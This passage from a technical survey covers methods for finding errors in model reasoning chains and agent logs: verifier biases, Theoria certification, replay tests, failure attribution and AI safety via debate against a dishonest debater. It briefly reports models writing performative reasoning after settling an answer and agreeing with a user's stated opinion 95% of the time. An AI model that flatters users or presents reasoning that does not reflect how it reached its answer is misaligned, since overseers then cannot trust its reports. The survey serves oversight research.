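Verifiers also tend to pass wrong steps that sound plausible. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, trace this partly to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are, because a faulty solution usually contains many correct steps before its first error. A verifier trained on such data can do fairly well by passing most steps.

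They measured the effect on PRMBench, which, as *GPRM* (2026) describes it, asks verifiers to find every wrong step as well as the first:

| Verifier | Correct steps passed | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% |

The Qwen verifier misses more than two-thirds of the wrong steps, although it has one of the best scores on ProcessBench. If it finds no errors in a chain, that is therefore only weak evidence that the chain is sound. The verifiers that catch more errors also reject more correct steps.

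To reduce the bias, Agrawal and colleagues train a verifier, PRISM, on pairs of steps that continue the same prefix, one right and one wrong, and reward it for scoring the right one higher. They also create extra wrong steps by taking a later step from the same solution and placing it too early. PRISM accepts 47.1% of wrong steps instead of 69.3%, but it also rejects 12.7% of correct steps, up from about 4.5%. The extra wrong steps might also teach it to reject a chain that merely skips an obvious intermediate step.

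A model may be worse at verifying its own chain than one written by another model. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ 32B correctly judged another model's flawed reasoning 44.1% of the time, but its own only 17.3% of the time. The two tests used different flawed solutions, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap. A verifier that wrote neither chain is still the safer choice.

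### How false alarms add up

Suppose a verifier never misses an error but raises a false alarm on 1% of correct steps, independently from step to step. The chance that a sound chain of n steps passes without an alarm is 0.99^n. This is 90% for 10 steps but 13% for 200 steps, so most sound chains of that length would get at least one false alarm.

| False alarms per correct step | 10 steps pass clean | 50 steps pass clean | 200 steps pass clean |
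|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 4.5% (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | 63% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 12.7% (PRISM) | 26% | 0.1% | almost never |

False alarms also make a verifier miss real errors if it stops at the first alarm. If the only error is at step 150 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, the verifier passes all 149 earlier steps only 22% of the time. In the other 78% of cases it sends the judge to a correct step, even though it would have recognised the error.

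In practice, false alarms are not independent. A verifier that misjudges steps in one writer's notation may flag them throughout one chain and nowhere in another, so more chains pass clean than the table suggests. On ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B passed between 83% and 96% of the sound solutions, depending on the set. If these had about ten steps each, independent false alarms at 4.5% per step would have let only 63% through. The false-alarm rate may also be lower on ProcessBench, because the 4.5% figure, from PRMBench, includes correct steps in chains that contain errors. But even if 83% of sound ten-step solutions pass, only about 2% of sound 200-step chains would pass at the same rate per step.

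### Scoring only the disputed steps

A second chain greatly reduces the number of steps that the verifier has to score. Suppose two chains of 200 steps make conflicting claims at only ten steps. A verifier with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about two false alarms over one whole sound chain, but only 0.1 on average over its ten contested steps. The two methods can work together as follows:

1. A program aligns the chains and finds the claims that conflict.
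2. The verifier scores each of these claims, given the steps that lead to it in its own chain.
3. The judge receives the contested steps in order of suspicion, along with the competing claim from the other chain.

The verifier ranks the steps, so there is no need for a threshold. The lowest-scoring step isn't necessarily the one to check first, though, because it may only make an earlier error more obvious. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) distinguishes the step where a failure becomes visible from the step where it began, and its method shortlists five candidate steps. A judge with such a list could start with the earliest contested step whose score is clearly low.

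Checking only disputed steps also makes each alarm more likely to be right. In the CoEvo experiments, about 44% of disputed steps contained an error, compared with about 9% of similar steps on which the chains agreed. At these error rates, if a verifier catches 31% of wrong steps and flags 4.5% of correct ones, as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B does, its alarms would be right about 84% of the time on disputed steps and about 40% of the time on agreed ones. The figures come from different kinds of problems, so these percentages are only illustrative.

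A passing score is much less informative. On the same assumptions, 36% of the disputed steps that the verifier passed would still be wrong, so a judge shouldn't drop a disputed step from the list just because it passed.

A stricter verifier makes sense when there are so few steps to score. PRISM would raise too many false alarms to test whether a 200-step chain is sound, but it would raise only one or two over ten contested steps. Its training also suits the task, because a judge at the first divergent step compares two continuations of essentially the same prefix to find the better one. The judge still has to work out the step, because both continuations may be wrong.

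### Checking every change with Theoria

A judge can't tell from a numerical score what is wrong with a step. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, have language models rewrite a solution so that someone can check each step against a stated reason. The rewritten solution is a series of states, each listing what has been established so far. The first state marks the answer as unknown. Every change from one state to the next needs a justification, which must be a fact given in the problem, a computation, or a citation of a known result.

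The central rule is that the justification must cover the whole change. If Δ is the set of changes between two states and L is the set of changes the justification permits, Δ must be contained in L. A new claim that the justification doesn't cover therefore fails the test, even if the claim is true.

In the school trip example, chain B includes £50 for adult tickets. In Theoria's format, the claim that adults pay £5 each would have to be added to the state before a later step could use it. Its only possible justification is that the problem gives it as a fact, and a judge who checked the problem would see that adults enter free. Comparing the two chains would miss the false ratio of one adult for every 10 pupils, but in Theoria's format that ratio would also need a justification, such as a computation, and 120 divided by 10 is 12, not 10.

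Separate language-model judges check the first state and each kind of justification. Theoria certifies the answer only if every part passes, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of steps. To limit false alarms, another model reviews each rejection and can overrule it only if all the judge's objections are trivial. Theoria can also add a standard convention as an explicit assumption, or send the solution back for a limited number of repairs. If the objections remain, it does not certify the answer.

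Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on expert-level questions from a checked version of Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 185 questions that ran to completion, Theoria certified 105 answers, and 96 of these (91.4%) matched the answer key. A panel of four models reviewed the nine mismatches and clearly ruled against Theoria on only one. The model that wrote the solutions could search the web and was right on 83.8% of all 185 questions, including 58 of the 80 whose answers Theoria declined to certify. Theoria's refusal to certify an answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

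Having a strong model give each whole answer a confidence score is simpler than Theoria's certification and selected correct answers just as reliably. The researchers tried this with two models and took the 105 answers each scored highest. Of these, 97 were right for one model and 98 for the other. But Theoria and the two models made partly different mistakes. Accepting the answers that at least two of the three accepted gave 109, of which 102 were right.

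Theoria did better at finding planted errors. The researchers generated 95 proofs with one error each and compared Theoria's judges with a single overall check by the same model, GPT-5.5:

| Planted error | Theoria | Overall check |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 29 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Invented citation | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Arithmetic error | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
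| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Nearly all of the advantage comes from catching hidden premises, as Saldivar and Slivinski predicted. Readers can see a wrong number in ordinary prose, but an unstated assumption becomes visible only when someone has to account for every change. They conclude that the format causes the difference, but the experiment doesn't fully establish this, because Theoria also used specialised judges and checked each step separately, and either could have helped. The errors were planted by a language model, and may be easier to spot than those that arise naturally.

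On 65 graduate-level science questions, Theoria certified 34 answers, of which 33 were right. It certified only 7 of the 22 answers in organic chemistry, where the reasoning was hard to put into this form. It can also miss a misreading at the start, such as taking "at most" to mean "at least", or a word whose meaning shifts gradually over several steps.

For a judge with two conflicting chains, the rewritten states could be more useful than the certificate. If both chains were available as lists of established claims, a program could compare the lists at any point, as a halving search requires. Saldivar and Slivinski did not test this. The model that rewrites a chain may also correct a mistake without marking the change, and the lists would then match where the original chains conflict. The judge should therefore check the disputed step in the original text as well.

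## Replaying from a step to see whether it decides the outcome

A verifier or a judge can find that a step is wrong, but that doesn't show whether the step affects the outcome. Chain B's headcount of 140, for example, is wrong but has no effect on the total. Replay tests a step's effect by having the model that wrote the chain continue it many times from just before the step and many times from just after it. The more the two sets of continuations differ in how often they reach a given answer, the more the outcome depends on the step.

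### How the test works

Let V(t) be the probability that the model reaches the given answer when it continues from the first t steps. The effect of step t is then

A(t) = V(t) − V(t−1).

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) call this the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. The given answer can be the correct one, if someone knows it, or the one the chain reached. A judge with two conflicting chains can count how often each chain's answer appears in the same set of continuations.

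Suppose the model continues chain B 100 times from the end of step 6, before any mention of tickets for adults, and 82 continuations end in £1,800. It then continues 100 times from the end of step 7, which adds £50 for those tickets. Now only 31 end in £1,800, in each case because the model notices that adults enter free. The share has fallen from 0.82 to 0.31, a change of 0.51. The standard error of the difference is

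√(0.82 × 0.18/100 + 0.31 × 0.69/100) ≈ 0.06,

so the true change is very probably between 0.39 and 0.63.

If the step is in the middle of a chain, these 200 continuations contain about as much text as 100 complete solutions. Testing every step takes less computing per step, because the samples taken after one step also serve as the samples before the next. But a chain of 154 steps, the average in *Reasoning Jury*, has 155 points to continue from. With 100 samples at each, that makes 15,500 continuations, or about as much text as 7,750 complete solutions. Locating the disputed steps first and replaying only from those takes much less computing.

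Detecting small effects takes even more samples. Du and colleagues calculate that with 50 continuations on each side, a comparison reliably detects only changes of about 0.28 or more. Detecting a change of 0.1 would take about 392 on each side. To avoid drawing that many at each step, they assumed that V stays level for a while and then jumps. A program looks for the jumps and pools the samples from all the steps between two of them, so a stretch of 25 steps with 50 samples each provides 1,250 samples.

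The assumption can fail when V rises gradually. In simulations where the rise took five steps, the program wrongly attributed it to a single step 81% of the time. Du and colleagues estimate that such gradual rises affect at most 13% of the solutions they studied.

### Why the first divergent step may fail the test

If we replayed from before and after step 4, the first divergent step, we would see almost no change in how often the model reaches £1,800, because the wrong headcount is harmless. Step 7 would pass the test, as in the invented figures above. A first divergent step can also fail the test because the model tends to correct the mistake later.

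A step can fail the test even when the rest of the argument depends on it. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that works out a logical expression piece by piece. The answer depends on every piece, but if the model always gets each one right, it reaches the correct answer as often when continuing from before a step as from after it. The step's measured effect is zero because the model would have written an equivalent step anyway.

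The same thing can happen with a mistake. Suppose the model mistakenly charges for the adults in 90 of 100 continuations from the end of step 6. Once step 7 contains that mistake, the share of continuations ending in £1,850 rises only from 0.90 to about 1, although correcting the mistake would change the answer. Resampling measures how much a step changed what the model was already likely to do. But whether a step is decisive depends, by definition, on what would have happened if the step had been right. To test that, someone has to put in a corrected step and continue from there.

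When two chains conflict, one chain's version of the disputed step can replace the other's. The model starts from the part on which the chains agree, then continues 100 times with chain A's version of the step and 100 times with chain B's. The difference in outcomes between the two sets is the effect of the disagreement, which can be measured without knowing in advance which version is right. However, a large difference doesn't identify the correct version, because a correct insight can change the outcome as much as a mistake can. In one solution that Du and colleagues studied, the model suspected an error in the coordinates of a point, and the chance of reaching its final, correct answer rose from 52% to 94%.

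### Guessing importance from the text

Replay is necessary because it is hard to tell which steps matter just by reading them. In the solution with the wrong coordinates, the model had earlier written a very similar sentence about a possible error in how it had set up the problem, and that sentence did not change its chances at all.

Du and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. Small Qwen3 models wrote ten solutions to each of 180 mathematics problems, and the researchers replayed from every step 50 times. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it had changed the chance of reaching the solution's own answer by more than 0.1. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, only about 2% of the steps were consequential. They then gave the solutions to other models and asked them to rate each step's effect.

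The judges were poor at identifying consequential steps. Each judge was scored on the proportion of its highly rated steps that were consequential, averaged over different cut-offs. Even perfect knowledge of the true effects would not give a perfect score, because the labels come from a limited number of samples. The researchers therefore estimated a realistic maximum by using half of the samples to predict labels based on the other half. The best judge scored a ninth of this maximum on problems from five of the sets and a sixth on those from another. None of the judges had more than 32 billion weights, and larger ones generally did better, so today's leading models may do better too.

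Training helped, mainly with wrong solutions. Of the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained models rated highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in solutions with wrong answers, compared with 8% to 16% in solutions with right answers. The figure for wrong solutions may overstate the models' ability, because a wrong answer often appears abruptly in the step that states it, which makes that step easy to pick out. A judge with two conflicting chains also doesn't know which answer, if either, is right, so can't tell how far to trust such a rating.

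Sometimes no single step decides the outcome. When the smallest model reasoned at length before answering, 59% of its wrong answers developed gradually, meaning that no single step accounted for half of the rise in the wrong answer's probability. The figure was 39% to 46% for models that wrote shorter solutions.

### When the model had already settled on an answer

A step can also have no effect because the model had already settled on its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for such steps in the output of nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. After each step, they converted the model's hidden state into probabilities for possible next tokens. If the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, they counted the model as committed to it. They then checked whether the text so far had stated the answer.

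The hidden state and the text matched at 61.9% of steps on average. For example, if a model becomes committed at step 3 of a ten-step solution and states the answer in step 9, the two match at steps 1, 2, 9 and 10 and differ at the other six, so the agreement is 40%. The average varied greatly with the task. One model scored 91.4% on a set of logic problems, and another scored 4.4% on a set of planning problems.

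In 58.0% of the mismatches, the probability of the answer hardly changed during the step. Li and colleagues interpret most of this text as written after the answer has settled, and two experiments support this interpretation. Replacing the text of such steps left the accuracy of the final answers almost unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. The model was also right 7.8 percentage points more often when they cut solutions short at one of these steps than when they cut at a random step. This second result is weaker evidence because these steps may tend to come later, so cutting there leaves more of the solution in place.

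The measure tracks only the correct answer, so it can't show when a model settled on a wrong one. It was tested only on models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Also, a model that is about to finish a calculation can naturally partly predict the result before writing it down.

Replay supports the same conclusion without using hidden states. Du and colleagues found that in 61% of the smallest model's solutions with long reasoning, it was more likely than not to reach the right answer from the first step onwards. Without long reasoning, the figure was 24%. In another experiment, they asked the model to judge who was in the wrong in 100 personal stories. At least one step was consequential in 58% of its responses when the question included no opinion to agree with, but in only 15% when it included one. The model agreed with the included opinion 95% of the time.

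A judge who wants to know whether an argument is sound has little need to know when the model's answer was settled, because a wrong step refutes the argument as written either way. The timing matters more to a developer who wants to know why the model gave a wrong answer, because the first contradiction between two texts may come after both answers were settled.

### Finding the decisive step in an agent's run

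Language-model agents search the web, run code and pass work to one another, and a failed run leaves a log of everything they did. The goal of research on failure attribution is to find the decisive step in such a log.

Replaying an agent's run is harder than replaying a derivation. Changing a step leads to different searches, tool results and messages between agents, and as *Who Broke the System?* points out, the apparent cause of the failure may then change from one replay to the next. A website may also have changed since the original run, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Most methods therefore ask a model to read the log and judge which correction would have made the run succeed.

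The usual test is Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs that Zhang and colleagues published with *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Its correct labels also come from reading the runs. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours on the labeling, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels before the group discussed them.

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of finding the decisive step with GPT-4o, a 2024 model:

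- **Whole log:** the model reads everything at once and names a step.
- **Step by step:** the model reads the log in order and stops at the first step it considers a mistake.
- **Halving search:** the model reads the log and says which half contains the mistake, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

One part of the collection contains logs of at most ten steps, from agent teams that a program assembled. The other contains logs of up to 130 steps, mostly or entirely from a team that people designed. The table shows how often each method found the exact step. Its token counts are for the long logs.

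| Method | Short logs, correct answer known | Short logs, answer unknown | Long logs, answer unknown | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 19.1% | 19.1% | 4.2% | |
| Whole log | 12.5% | 13.5% | 3.5% | 17,106 |
| Step by step | 25.5% | 15.3% | 8.8% | 87,720 |
| Halving search | 24.0% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 34,659 |

None of the methods worked well. When the model wasn't given the correct answer, all three did worse on the short logs than choosing a step at random. Accuracy fell to almost zero on the longest logs. But reading the whole log was the best way to identify the responsible agent, so Zhang and colleagues combined two methods. The model first named an agent after reading the whole log, then went through that agent's steps one by one. This raised the accuracy on long logs to 12.3%, but took 149,177 tokens.

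### Why halving is unreliable here

Exact bisection compares two recorded states at the midpoint and gets a definite answer. The model in this experiment has only one log and nothing to compare it with. To choose the half that contains the decisive step, it has to take the whole run into account, because an agent may later repair a mistake made in the first half, and a failure in the second half may result from an earlier mistake. After each choice, the model sees only the half it chose, so it loses the context needed to detect a wrong choice.

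The wrong choices are also likely to favor the later half. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page and spends the following steps trying to recover. The failed attempts to recover look worse than the click that caused them, so a model that picks the half with the most obvious trouble will tend to pick the later one.

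In their tests, the accuracy of halving also depended heavily on the model. On the same short logs from Who&When, the method found the right step 22.2% of the time with GPT-4o and 2.7% with Qwen3.5-9B. On another collection, CORRECT-ERROR, it found the right step 9.7% of the time with GPT-4o and 59.9% with the Qwen model. Halving may therefore work in a particular setting, but a developer would have to test it there first.

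### Tracing a failure back to its source

Newer methods do much better, partly because the models have improved. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) gave the short logs to Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model. Just by reading each whole log, without knowing the correct answer, it found the exact step in 46.4% of cases, compared with 13.5% for GPT-4o in the original study.

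Bakish and colleagues then gave the model the log in a different form. In their full system, one agent turns the log into a graph. Each node covers one or more steps and describes what an agent received and produced. An arrow shows that a later node used something from an earlier one, with a note on what it was and how it caused trouble. A second agent starts at a suspicious node and follows the arrows backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier node only if the original log confirms that the error came from there. The numbers of logs in the table are calculated from the percentages and the test's total of 125 logs.

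| What Claude Opus 5 works from | Exact step found | Number of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Original log | 46.4% | 58 |
| Log with consecutive steps by the same agent grouped together | 48.8% | 61 |
| Graph with one node for each such group | 52.0% | 65 |
| Adaptive graph, read as a single text | 50.4% | 63 |
| Adaptive graph, explored step by step | 55.2% | 69 |

The full system found 11 more of the 125 decisive steps than the plain reading. Neighbouring rows differ by only two to six logs, so it isn't clear how much each change contributes. With the older Claude Sonnet 4, just grouping the steps by agent raised accuracy from 20.6% to 48.4%. This change takes almost no work and may account for much of the benefit for weaker models.

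The full system's answer was within three steps of the right one in 84.0% of cases. This is easier than it sounds because the logs have at most ten steps. In a ten-step log, always choosing step 5 would be within three steps of seven of the ten positions. Even without a graph, using the log with grouped steps gave 80.0%. On the long logs, the full system found the exact step in only 29.3% of cases (17 of 58), compared with 22.4% for reading the whole log and 25.9% for going step by step.

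*Who Broke the System?* presents AgentLocate, in which a model picks a step and three evaluators with different instructions each review the choice, propose a step of their own and give a confidence level. A vote weighted by confidence determines the final step. The researchers then train the first model on these reviews. On a test set of short logs, a trained model with 7 billion weights found the exact step in 38.1% of cases, compared with 19.1% for the same model reading the whole log without this training. These percentages are consistent with 16 and 8 correct answers out of 42 logs. Bakish and colleagues split the data differently, so their 55.2% is not directly comparable.

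The trained model still tended to blame agents that check results or look things up, often late in a run, where earlier errors first become visible. This tendency is partly justified, because these agents did cause many of the failures.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues correct for late blame with a calculation. Their system, SOAP, gives each step i a score S(i), which is high if the step fits poorly with patterns common to many failed runs. It then estimates how much each later step drew on step i, from how strongly an open model's attention connects the two when it reads the log. With B(i) as the average score of the later steps, weighted by these connections, the new score is

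S(i) + γB(i),

where γ is between 0 and 1. Suppose the wrong click has a score of 0.6 and the last failed attempt to recover has 0.7. If the steps after the click have a weighted average of 0.6 and γ is 0.5, the click rises to 0.9. The last step has nothing after it and stays at 0.7, so the system blames the click.

With Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the exact step in 47.6% of the short logs and 34.5% of the long ones. The best method that prompts the same model reached 39.7% and 21.8%. SOAP needs no labelled steps for its reference patterns, although the researchers used a labelled set to choose settings such as γ. The test on long logs covered only about 29 runs.

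### Imagining the correction or making it

Another system, EMFA, described in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to the definition of a decisive step. It starts from the point where the failure becomes visible and traces the information that led to it back through the log. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and for each one a model judges whether a minimal repair would have prevented the failure.

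Liao and colleagues report beating the previous best results by 4.40 percentage points on the short logs and 3.45 on the long ones. With 58 long logs, 3.45 points is a difference of two logs. The model also only predicts what would happen in the repaired run. If it is wrong about how a website or another agent would have responded, it will misjudge the repair. Comparing its judgments with human labels may not reveal this, because the annotators also had to imagine the repaired run.

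Real replays would be a better test, but they take a lot of time and money. *Who Broke the System?* compared AgentLocate with AgenTracer, a 2025 system that uses replays. Including training, AgenTracer took 6,752 seconds and cost $3.20 on the long logs, while AgentLocate took 315 seconds and cost $0.15. AgenTracer was also usually less accurate in that comparison.

Because an agent's run is far longer than a single written solution, a sensible compromise is to let a model shortlist a few steps and replay only those. A decisive error should have a large effect, so a few replays can be enough. Suppose the agents succeed in 5% of replays with the original step and 60% with a corrected one. With ten replays of each, the standard error of that 55-point difference is about 17 points. Replaying only works if the developer can restore the files, messages and web pages as they were at that step.

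### Comparing two runs directly

A developer can compare two runs of the same agent on the same task and look for the first action that differs. Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) did this in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, using a system that answers questions about software products by searching the documentation. They asked 739 questions ten times each with the same model, documents and settings, which gave 45 pairs of runs per question, or 33,255 in all. A language model removed the pairs whose answers meant the same thing, leaving 8,092. A program then compared the two logs in each remaining pair and recorded where the actions first differed.

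| First difference between the runs | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Searches (their number, type or content) | 43.9% |
| Only the text of the final answer | 18.0% |
| Written reasoning | 17.0% |
| One run took additional steps | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The most common specific difference, accounting for 20.1% of the pairs, was the number of searches the agent started at once in the first round. For example, on a question about usage reports, one run began with four searches and another with three.

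The first difference between two runs may not be what made their answers differ, because two runs can search differently and still find the same page. To learn whether the number of searches matters, Gupta and colleagues would have to check how often that number also differed between runs with equivalent answers, or replay runs with the number held fixed. They suggest holding such choices fixed as future work. The percentages also depend on how similar two searches or pieces of reasoning must be to count as the same, and the researchers did not test other thresholds.

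In the 18.0% of pairs where only the final text differed, no earlier action could explain the difference. In 185 of these pairs, the two answers directly contradicted each other on a fact. A judge would have to check the disputed claim against the documentation.

Developers can also compare runs this way to find out what a change to an agent does. Suppose a developer gives a bug-fixing agent a skill, which is a file of instructions that the agent can load for a particular kind of task. Runs with the skill may take many more or fewer steps than runs without it, so matching them by step number would make little sense. Dynamic time warping can handle different lengths, but it would still pair extra steps with unrelated ones. It is easier to divide each run into phases, such as finding the bug, planning a repair, editing the code and testing it, and compare what each run had achieved by the end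 of each phase. If both runs found the same bug but planned different repairs, the judge can start with the plans.

A single pair of runs can't show that the skill caused the difference, because two runs without it may differ just as much. Even ten runs with the skill and ten without are usually too few. If seven succeed with it and five without it, the difference in success rate is 0.20 with a standard error of about 0.21, so it could easily be due to chance. Replaying with and without the skill from the end of the last phase on which the runs agree would remove the variation from earlier phases and leave less of each run to repeat.

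## Debates that narrow a dispute to one claim

The methods so far start from finished texts, so someone has to find afterwards where they diverge. In a debate, the two sides find that point themselves, because each has to respond to the other's last claim. Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, mainly as a way to train models. Two copies of a model would argue in front of a person, the model would be rewarded for winning, and after many debates it should learn that honest answers win. The same rules can also help a judge settle a single dispute between two chains.

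Both debaters see the question and state an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge picks the one who gave the most true and useful information. The method assumes that it is harder to lie in such a debate than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

### Following one line of argument

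Two debaters are arguing over where a judge should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind and concedes. Nobody lists every argument about beaches, weather and fares. A debater who switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through loses, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska.

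The judge therefore follows one path through what may be an enormous tree of arguments and counterarguments. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters choose their best reply each time. If the second debater hadn't known about the expedited service, the judge would have wrongly ruled out Bali.

Irving and colleagues also imagine a dispute over a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in a field the judge has never studied. One debater claims that Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake. By calling it the first, this debater accepts everything before it, and so can't keep switching objections. The other debater defends the lemma by deriving it from earlier results, and the two continue until they disagree about a single inference.

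The judge may be able to check an inference without understanding its terms. Suppose both debaters accept that forgetful functors are unique, that left adjoints are unique, and that a certain free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still conclude that the free functor is unique. Irving and colleagues expect this example to make readers uneasy, because a debater might include a statement that only looks logical.

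### What a weak judge can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues use an analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to estimate how much debate could expand the range of questions a judge can settle. They replace the human judge with a program that can do only quick calculations, so on its own it can answer only questions that are quick to solve. If one expert shows it a solution, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check, such as a sudoku. Adding a critic lets it settle whether there is a plan to which nobody has a fatal objection, and each further reply lets it settle questions that involve one more layer of objection and response.

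If the number of replies can grow with the length of the question, the program can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only moderately with the length of the question. The computer's calculation may be far too long for anyone to read. The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which could take unlimited computing power.

*Writeup*, a report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on debates between people that they ran at OpenAI in late 2019, gives a small example that shows how the judge can manage with so little work. A dishonest debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20, when there are 8. To support the total, this debater has to split it, for instance into 5 primes up to 10 and 4 from 11 to 20. The honest debater knows that there are only 4 primes up to 10 and disputes that count. The dishonest debater then splits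 the 5 into 3 primes up to 5 and 2 from 6 to 10. The honest debater disputes the second count, and the judge checks the five numbers from 6 to 10 and finds only one prime, 7.

If a claimed count of the primes in a range is false, and the counts for its two halves add up to it, at least one of those counts is also false and can be disputed. However large the range, the judge only has to check that the halves add up each time and, at the end, whether one number is prime.

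### Making honesty affordable

An honest debater has to know which half is false, and for a hard problem that may take more computing power than any real model has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) therefore limits the work required of both the honest debater and the judge, and calls a debate that meets both limits doubly efficient. The honest debater must be able to win with about as much computation as it would take to solve the problem directly, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge must need far less, and ideally only a fixed number of human judgements however long the computation is.

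In this model, the defender carries out written instructions and reports the result, and the challenger disputes it. Some instructions call for human judgement, such as deciding whether a passage in a contract is acceptable. For these, the debaters predict what a person would say, and the judge gives an opinion only on the step they end up disputing.

The first protocol works by halving:

1. The defender writes out the state halfway through the computation.
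2. The challenger says which half contains an error.
3. They repeat this with the chosen half until one step is left.
4. The judge checks that every state the defender wrote is a valid one and that the last step is correct.

This resembles the referee's search between two servers, except that only the defender reports states. An honest challenger can rerun the first half and compare the result with the state the defender reported at the midpoint. If they match, the error must be in the second half. Each rerun is half as long as the one before, so together they are shorter than one full run.

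For a computation of T steps with states of size S, the judge's work is proportional to S × log T. With a million steps, the judge looks at about 20 states, and only the last step of the judge's work can require human judgement.

In the second protocol, the defender writes out the whole computation. The challenger names one wrong step and the earlier entries it depends on, and the judge reads only those. The judge's work is proportional to l × log T, where l is the length of the question a person has to answer. The size of the state no longer matters, and the logarithm appears only because a longer computation needs longer step numbers. Each debater has to run the computation once.

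The judge checks whether a step follows from what the defender wrote earlier, so the challenger doesn't have to name the first error. In chain B of the school trip example, "120 + 10 = 140" fails this test, while "140 people need 3 buses" passes. This avoids the difficulty of grading steps that come after a mistake. However, a defender who wrote chain B's false ratio of adults to pupils would also lose if the challenger pointed to it, even though the ratio doesn't affect the total. This isn't a problem in the theory, where an honest defender never makes a mistake, but a real model with the right answer could lose a debate over an error that doesn't affect that answer.

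### Steps that depend on chance

Both protocols assume that each step has one correct result. Irving and colleagues had already pointed out that halving can fail if steps involve chance. A dishonest debater could pick a favorable outcome for every step, so that each looks plausible on its own even though the whole sequence is almost impossible. The judge would find nothing wrong with whichever step the challenger chose.

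To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have the defender state a probability for each step instead of choosing the outcome. Each debater then supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and record the step as "yes" if the result is no greater than the stated probability. Neither debater can influence the outcome as long as the other chooses at random. The challenger can stop the debate at any step where the stated probability is wrong.

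Suppose the task is to review studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear flaws. The defender excludes one study and predicts that three-quarters of people would find it flawed. If the challenger objects, human raters read the study. The defender wins if the share of raters who find it flawed is close enough to three-quarters.

The number of ratings depends on how sensitive the final result is to small errors in the predictions. Let K be the most that the probability of the final result can change, in percentage points, if every prediction is off by up to one percentage point. The number of ratings is then proportional to K² and doesn't grow with the length of the computation. Even with K = 1, the formula in the proof still gives about 20 million ratings for the one disputed step, because the judge has to detect an error of 1 in 600. A tighter proof might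 need fewer, but the formula is no guide to how many ratings a practical debate should use.

The protocols also need both a written argument that a person with enough time could verify in full and debaters that accurately predict human judgements. If the task is to devise a plan, the defender writes the plan and a justification for it, and the challenger can dispute any step of either.

### Naming one step among a million

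*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works out how little a judge can read and still reach the right verdict. It measures this in bits, each a 0 or a 1, and treats a calculation as a network of gates, which are simple operations that each take two bits and produce one.

The defender writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger names a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the gate's name, its output and its two inputs. If there are m gates, the name takes log₂ m bits, because b bits can distinguish 2^b gates. The output and the two inputs take one bit each, so the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits in all. For 1,048,576 gates, the name takes 20 bits and the judge reads 23.

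The debaters can also work backwards from the final output. They take turns pointing to the input they say is responsible for the current gate's value, until they reach a bit of the original question, which the judge looks up. The judge reads one bit per turn and one for the final check, so the total is the network's depth (the number of gates on its longest path) plus 1. This suits short, wide calculations, but for a network with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge would read 1,001 bits instead of 23.

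No judge can read many fewer than log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the question. If a judge reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on the earlier ones, there are fewer than 2^ℓ positions the judge could read across all possible inputs. Those positions must include all n bits of the question, so ℓ must be at least log₂ n. Choosing at random saves at most about 3 bits if the judge must be right at least two-thirds of the time.

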